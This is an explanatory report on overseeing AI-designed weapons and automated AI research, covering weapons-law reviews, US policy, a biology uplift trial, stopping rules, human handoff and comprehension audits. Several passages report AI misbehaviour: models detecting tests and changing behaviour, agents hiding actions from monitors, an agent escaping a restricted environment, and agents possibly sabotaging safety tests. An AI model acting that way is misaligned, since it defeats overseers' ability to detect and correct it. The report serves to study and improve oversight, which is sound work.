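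A reviewer must first ask whether a treaty bans the whole category of weapon, as treaties do for biological and chemical weapons. If one does, the reviewer doesn't need to understand in detail how the design works. If no treaty bans it, the reviewer asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, and whether they can limit its effects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

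Article 36 leaves large gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, so the secrecy problem remains. The duty does not bind an armed group or a company acting on its own. The review also covers only whether a weapon is lawful, not whether it is safe for the world. A state could correctly find that a new missile is legal without considering whether building it would set off an arms race.

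A state's duty to review the legality of a new weapon begins when it studies the weapon, but a research agent may generate thousands of candidate designs in an afternoon, too many for lawyers to review. Lawyers could instead review the search before it starts, including its objective and the score that the agents try to raise, and then review every design that people select for development. If they reviewed only the finished weapon, the government would already have spent its money and officials would have a reason to want approval.

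### US policy on autonomous weapons

AI-made weapons are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons. An AI-made weapon is one that a research agent designed, and it could be as simple as a new shape for a shell. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike, though human engineers may have designed every part of it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

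The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers only autonomy. The department first issued it in 2012, and the 2023 version was its first major update (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP, 2026, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*). This does not require a person to approve each strike, although many people believe it does (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for falling short of the "meaningful human control" that many countries want a treaty to require.

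The 2023 version of the directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain (DefenseScoop, 2023). If followed strictly, this requirement would keep a targeting program that nobody can explain out of an autonomous weapon. But the directive doesn't apply to unguided munitions, such as an AI-made shell, or to autonomous systems for use in cyberspace. The cyberspace exclusion matters more, because research agents produce software more easily than anything else.

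The directive may already have changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and told the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the update, which was due within 90 days. Anyone applying the policy would need to check which version is in force. The same order requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). It does not specify whether speed or assurance takes priority when they conflict.

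In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Committee approval alone does not make such a provision law.

#### Pressure to approve weapons faster

Some recent rules press reviewers to decide quickly. A Pentagon memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. An official who refuses a request must give written reasons, and if there is no decision after 30 days, the requester alerts the defence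 secretary's office. Some details may differ, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance in November 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

There is a good case for fast approval here, because hostile drones are a present danger, delays can lead to deaths, and most of these weapons are of familiar kinds. The memorandum also leaves the rules on using them unchanged. The same deadlines would be unwise for an unfamiliar AI-made design, because ten days is enough to read a file about a known type of weapon but not to find out how a new type fails.

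Under the memorandum, the armed services also won't repeat a safety review of the same system unless a material change creates a new risk. That is sensible when engineers know what each part does, but they can't be sure which changes are material in a design nobody understands. Thompson's evolved circuit performed worse after he moved it to another part of the same chip, a change most engineers would have considered trivial.

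The department is more cautious about code. Guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. This is the right kind of rule, but human review may decline under pressure for output, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

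That pressure will probably grow. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memorandum of 30 November, the command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. The memorandum concerns how the military organises and buys such weapons, and does not say that research agents will design them.

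#### No treaty yet

Governments have not agreed on binding international rules for autonomous weapons. A UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 gave experts two more years to develop an international instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts may still recommend that the instrument be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions at the conference require consensus, so one country can block them.

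The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would cover some designs that nobody understands, but not research, or an AI-made weapon that leaves every targeting decision to a soldier.

### Schmidt's warning and his drones

Schmidt, who warned that people might have to unplug self-improving AI, also supports AI-controlled weapons. In late 2024 he told PBS that the right way to fight is to keep people well back and put the weapons in front, with AI controlling them over a network. He added that people should keep "meaningful" control. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* reports that he was developing a company, White Stork, which had supplied Ukraine with drones that use AI.

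Someone can consistently believe that AI-guided drones save soldiers' lives and that an AI system which improves itself is dangerous. But his support for drones involves a tension that he has partly acknowledged. Jaworek quotes him as saying, "Compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk." If networked drones react in less than a second, a person who has to approve each strike will slow them down, and a commander whose enemy has removed that step will be tempted to remove it too.

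Gizmodo argues that Schmidt is promoting his own investments when he warns about AI. His financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence before accepting his claims about how wars should be fought, but a weaker reason to dismiss his warning, because the argument doesn't depend on his authority. Wiener made much the same point about fast machines in 1960.

### Foreseeing the effects of a design nobody understands

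A weapons reviewer has to predict what a weapon will do, and for some designs this is possible without being able to explain how the weapon works. Suppose a research agent writes a targeting program for a small drone, and no engineer can explain how the program chooses a target. The reviewer can still use the hardware to work out limits that hold whatever the program does. The drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour and its battery lasts 30 minutes, so it can't travel more than 30 kilometres from its launch point. It carries one small charge, which can destroy a vehicle but not a town.

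From these limits, a reviewer can tell the worst that one drone can do, but not whom it will attack. Knowing the worst may be enough over open sea with only warships in range. In a city, the reviewer also needs to know whether the program can tell a soldier from a civilian, and has to rely on tests to find out. The weaknesses of testing described earlier are more serious here because an enemy will deliberately create conditions that the testers left out. For example, an enemy might disguise a military truck as an ambulance, or trick the drone into attacking a real ambulance.

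A hundred drones that exchange information may behave in ways that tests of a single drone don't reveal, just as OpenAI's agents together did things that METR concluded none could have done alone. The reviewer should therefore ask for tests of the largest group that soldiers will launch.

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, described the standard well. According to AP, he could imagine AI choosing targets, but people must be confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A reviewer who is confident of that only under certain conditions can approve the weapon for those conditions and forbid its use under any others. The approval should lapse when someone changes or retrains the program.

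For some weapons, reviewers can't use physical limits or tests to predict the effects. Nobody can measure how a new infectious agent would spread through a population without releasing it, and a self-copying program may reach computers its makers don't know about. This ignorance is itself a reason to refuse a design, because Article 36 requires a state to determine whether the weapon would be lawful, and a reviewer who can't tell what it will do can't honestly make that determination.

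Military planners may object that armies have always used weapons with uncertain effects, but there is little uncertainty about a new artillery shell because it resembles thousands of earlier ones. They may also object that a rival might not hold back. This is a better argument, but it supports research into defences more than it supports using a weapon whose effects might reach one's own population.

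### Somebody still has to make it

The best argument against alarm is that a dangerous design harms nobody until somebody obtains the materials, makes the weapon, tests it and gets it to work outside a laboratory. They may fail or attract attention at each stage. According to The Straits Times, the research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that turning AI-generated knowledge into a biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and practical laboratory work. A design that nobody understands is in one respect harder to use, because its maker can't work out why it failed.

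*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of part of this argument. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, to complete tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

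Four of the 77 participants who had AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 who did not (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment.

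#### How much the trial can show

The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. Its results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves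 less weight than a planned one.

The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks. But it may also understate the danger. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and those who used it more did no better, so they may not have known how to use it effectively.

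The models in the trial are also old. It ran from June to August 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The agents in the earlier sections ran on much newer models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with AI connected to automated laboratory equipment. Jedlička's hybrid systems, in which AI directs robots, are a step towards such equipment. If a robot can do the skilled handwork, a result that depends on people's lack of manual skill becomes less relevant.

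#### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's findings concern people with more skill and money. In June 2026 it published a system card, a report on abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

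These findings are consistent with the trial's results. Novices struggle mainly with the practical work, and advice on a screen helps little with that. A well-resourced group already has a laboratory and people who know how to use it, so better advice may be what it lacks. The difficulty of making the weapon therefore gives the least protection against a government or a wealthy organisation.

The CB-2 judgement is more relevant to unfamiliar designs. It suggests that in mid-2026 AI was more useful for weapons that experts already know about than for inventing new ones. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is a company's assessment of one of its own models. It also does not cover specialised design tools that an agent could use, such as those in the studies by Urbina, Wittmann and their colleagues.

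#### Software needs no factory

The argument about making things hardly applies to software, because a program that attacks computers is ready to use once somebody has written it, and testing it may take minutes. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese-speaking hacking group used swarms of AI agents against about 50 organisations. In one month, the agents found more than a dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities in network equipment. A lead agent divided each job among others, and the people behind the attacks didn't have to understand every step.

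Defenders can use the same abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI released a model for approved security professionals, and said it had found unknown vulnerabilities in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on who finds a weakness first and how quickly its owner can repair it. A browser that updates itself can be repaired quickly, but repairs take much longer for a machine in a power station that is hard to switch off.

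A reviewer can therefore ask what obstacles remain between having a design file and causing harm with it. Making a new molecule may require rare materials, a skilled chemist and the approval of a supplier who checks orders, and each gives somebody a chance to intervene. Reviewers can be less alarmed by the molecule if those obstacles still exist and the likely user can't simply pay to overcome them. For a program that attacks power stations, the only remaining step may be the decision to release it, so reviewers have to examine it before the file leaves the laboratory.

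## Deciding whether the research may continue

Rejecting one design doesn't stop the agents from producing many more, so someone also has to decide whether the research may continue. A stopping rule sets out in advance which condition halts the work, who checks for it, and what has to happen before the work restarts. Schmidt named several conditions for shutting the system down, but not who would check for them or when it could be switched on again.

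Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare such measures early, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Companies also have reason to prepare early, because managers who first discuss a limit on the day their agents reach it will be thinking about release dates and competitors.

### Four possible rules

| Stop when | What the rule detects | How late it triggers | What it can miss |
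|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability appears | A model that could do serious harm | After somebody has built and tested the model | Abilities that the tests don't cover or the model hides |
| AI does too large a share of the research | Dependence on agents | Early, perhaps long before any harm | Whether people still understand the work |
| Review falls behind | Work that nobody has properly checked | Months late if the evidence is defects in use, sooner if the company plants flaws | Errors unlike the planted ones |
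| The responsible people can't explain the work | Loss of understanding | After people accept the work, but possibly before its release | Deliberate misuse, and mistakes by people who do understand the work |

Company safety frameworks mostly base the decision to continue research on dangerous capabilities or signs of misbehaviour. A rule based on capabilities concerns harm directly, but it depends on tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The rule also applies only to the model, not to what it produces, so an agent that passes every test could still find a dangerous molecule in a million attempts.

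A limit on AI's share of the research would be reached earlier, but nobody knows where to set it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. But participants doubted that anyone could define a useful limit. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

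An average can also hide the projects that matter most. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the research that Claude "led" would be the same whether Claude led about a quarter of the tasks in each of ten equal projects, or every task in one project and 18% of the tasks in the other nine. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

Measuring whether review has fallen behind is harder than it looks. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50. This implies at least 50 million transcripts a week, so the share that people review is at most

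50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

The figure covers safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It leaves out engineers who read their own agents' code.

If people have read only a tiny share of the work behind a result, that doesn't prove the result is unsafe. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens to produce its Navier–Stokes proof. One person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to read it all, but nobody has to, because Lean checked the main theorem. A limit on how much of the work can go unread would have blocked one of the best-supported results that agents have produced.

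A better trigger is the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airports already test their staff this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

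### Which decisions stay with people

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from a company's staff to its agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. The transfer has gone furthest in doing the work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Review is also shifting quickly to agents. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model.

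Handoff is complete when agents build their successors with no human direction, work, review or approval. Pistillo and colleagues say the companies expect this in 2027 or 2028. They mainly fear that a company will unknowingly hand its research to agents with the wrong goals. Those agents could pass the same goals to their successors and sabotage the tests that would have revealed those goals. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, although faster progress would leave people less time to notice.

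The paper proposes disclosure but sets no threshold at which research must stop. It asks a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a reporting standard. Companies would report how many planted flaws they miss, how long people take to deal with an alarm, and how much computing power agents can use on experiments without permission. They would also list the decisions that only people may make and report each time an agent made one.

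That list could serve as a stopping rule. If an agent approved a training run that only a person was allowed to approve, the company would halt the run. It is easier to establish that an agent broke this rule than that people have stopped understanding the research, provided that the agents can't alter the records. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but it hasn't said which ones.

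A manager's signature alone would not be enough to let the research continue. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. How much of this was due to the agent depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. To check whether managers are rubber-stamping agents' proposals, Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving them some deliberately flawed ones and counting how many they reject.

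### When oversight becomes empty

A person's approval means something only if they understand enough of what they are approving. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding of a task that someone must keep, while working with AI, to oversee the task and answer for the outcome. They use "empty oversight" for cases below the threshold, where a person still has the authority to intervene but can't work out what went wrong or what to do about it.

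People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer may forget a language's syntax, but must know which conditions the program always has to satisfy, how it can fail and why its parts fit together as they do. Lin and colleagues distinguish this knowledge from attentiveness. An attentive supervisor may notice a fault at once and still be unable to fix it.

They expect oversight to fail abruptly because people won't notice their loss of understanding while the AI works well. Even a modest loss could have a large effect. Suppose an engineer must understand five separate parts of a system to repair a fault. If the engineer has a 90% chance of understanding each part, the chance of understanding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 70% per part it falls to 17%, and at 50% to 3%.

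Lin and colleagues argue that a threshold exists, but they don't measure it or give a number for it, and it would differ between jobs. In the calculation, the chance of a repair falls steeply but smoothly, so there may be no single point at which oversight collapses. The idea is still useful because it suggests testing what people can do without AI, which is the basis of the comprehension audit.

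### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues propose the audit for leading AI companies, and they acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with it. Regulators already test nuclear operators' knowledge, but the principles behind a reactor are much better understood than those behind modern AI.

#### How an audit would work

The auditors would preferably come from outside the company. They need as much expertise as the staff they question, access to the code and records, and enough time at the company to learn how it works. They audit one "contribution" at a time, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions or a change in how the company trains a model. A contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

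Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or seem to have had little human review. They study the records before telling the team. If the evidence of understanding is already good or the risk is low, they can skip the meeting and explain why in writing. They cannot skip it for contributions in the required random sample.

The team then gets too little notice to make up for missing understanding. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how many days. If the meeting doesn't happen within the allowed time, the contribution goes on hold as if it had failed.

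The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after accepting the work. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, somebody on the team must be able to explain it.

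The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and to know the findings and their analysis well. It can fail because of a single critical gap in its understanding, but not because of a poor scientific judgement, as long as it understands what it did.

A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing the gap. After a failure, no individual is punished, but the company must pause development of the contribution and the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has caught up. A unit that fails repeatedly or in a critical system loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

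The team can correct a draft of the report and then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal committee. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team time to study. The restrictions stay in force until the board decides.

#### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − f, and n independent choices all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is

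p = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Rearranging gives (1 − f)^n = 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − f) gives the number of audits:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 25% of contributions would fail, reviewers need to check 17 to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01, rounded up). The table gives the numbers for other failure rates.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
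|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest number. That many would probably reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but even 17 passes in a row would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 16% of contributions would fail. The audits would be a poor way to find one badly understood project among a hundred, so auditors also have to look for warning signs.

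The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the 25% in the formula becomes 12.5%, and a 99% chance of catching at least one failure takes 35 audits instead of 17.

#### Cost and coaching

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits without binding consequences. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding and providing access. At that rate, 90 audits in a quarter would need about eight full-time auditors. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but it might struggle to find eight independent people with the right expertise.

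The larger burden is the time staff need to understand the work. If agents finish a contribution in a day and the team needs a week to understand it, the team can accept only one a week. The audit reduces risk partly by causing this delay, but the delay is also why a company with competitors would want to weaken the audit.

Teams might study for the audit or memorise explanations that an AI system wrote for them. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. In one of the paper's invented examples, a team answers general questions about the design well and fails only when an auditor asks a follow-up. Studying the work before accepting it is fine, because the audit is meant to encourage that. The promise not to punish individuals removes only some of the pressure to cheat, because a failed audit can still delay their colleagues' release.

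#### When no person could understand the work

Because the audit exempts the root causes of a model's behaviour, its standard depends on what the industry knows. If future models become harder for everyone to understand, a team could pass while knowing less about its model than teams know about theirs today.

Ordinary code and research methods have no such exemption. If an agent produced a program that no person could ever understand, its team could never pass the audit, which would amount to a ban. A ban is sensible for a program that controls other agents, but it would be too strict for a mathematical proof that Lean has checked, such as the Yang–Mills proof.

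When a team can't explain a design, the company could ask it to explain the evidence for the design instead. The team would have to say exactly what a proof establishes, which conditions the tests covered and what limits the harm if the design fails. If it can't do that either, nobody has a sound basis for approving the design. This exception should be rare and need outside approval, or teams will use it for work they simply haven't read.

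### Keeping people inside the research

An audit finds a loss of understanding after it has happened. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, want to prevent the loss by building AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. They call this co-improvement. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments, run them and analyse the results together. Developers would create tests of how well AI collaborates and train it to do better, as they have done with programming.

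Weston and Foerster argue that research would be both faster and safer with people working alongside AI at each step than with people removed. They think people and AI have complementary skills, and that people who take part at each step can redirect research that is going wrong. Their paper contains no experiment comparing the two approaches.

The claim about speed looks doubtful by late 2026. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, a session could finish up to five times as fast. The company's total output would rise by less, since it can run other sessions while one waits, but a competitor still has much to gain by leaving people out.

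The safety argument is stronger, because people who do part of the research have a better chance of understanding it. However, Weston and Foerster also expect AI to surpass people in more and more respects, and successful collaboration to eventually produce a system that can improve itself. A researcher could then be present at every step without contributing anything, and companies would need something like the comprehension audit to detect this.

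Carter's proposal for separate AI systems that explain discoveries is another alternative to slowing down. The argument for it is that a halt delays useful medicines and materials without helping anyone understand them better, whereas a good explanation lets people oversee more. Chan, Winter and colleagues also point out that a government could abuse the power to slow research by exempting a company it favours.

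A company could check whether an explanation of a design is true, and not just convincing, by having people study the explanation and then predict, without AI, how the design will behave in conditions they haven't seen. If an experiment confirms most of their predictions, they have learned something real about the design from the explanation. This test isn't possible when the experiment would be too dangerous, as with an infectious agent. Explanation systems are therefore a good reason to shorten a pause once they have passed tests like this, but the possibility that they will work isn't a reason to skip the pause.

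### What companies and governments have done

AI companies paused work several times in 2026, but none of these pauses came about because staff could not explain the work.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability as the reasons. OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended before starting the large run. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier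 training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also adopted a stopping rule for individual runs. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

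Such a rule can be broken, as happened in September after an agent reached an outside chatbot from a restricted environment. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but ending the run took another 2.5 hours. That was five times the limit OpenAI had set in August.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and barred internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw that affected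 its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work at short notice. But OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them.

#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also wants governments to require this. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither pledge includes testing whether staff understand their work, although the evaluators would be well placed to do so.

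Voluntary access has already proved limited. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power goes to safety was also dropped midway.

#### Article 14 and other laws

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring human understanding. Developers must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't make clear how much understanding is enough. It also covers only the AI system and not its output, so a supervisor could know a research agent's limitations well without understanding anything about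 a molecule it designed.

The Act exempts AI systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, as well as those for purely military purposes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, two bills introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let cabinet secretaries issue emergency orders to AI companies. In November a California agency recommended requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Neither the emergency orders nor the reports would test what the people in charge understand. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could also limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a set period. Such a limit would give people more time to study what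 agents produce, but would not require anyone to do so.
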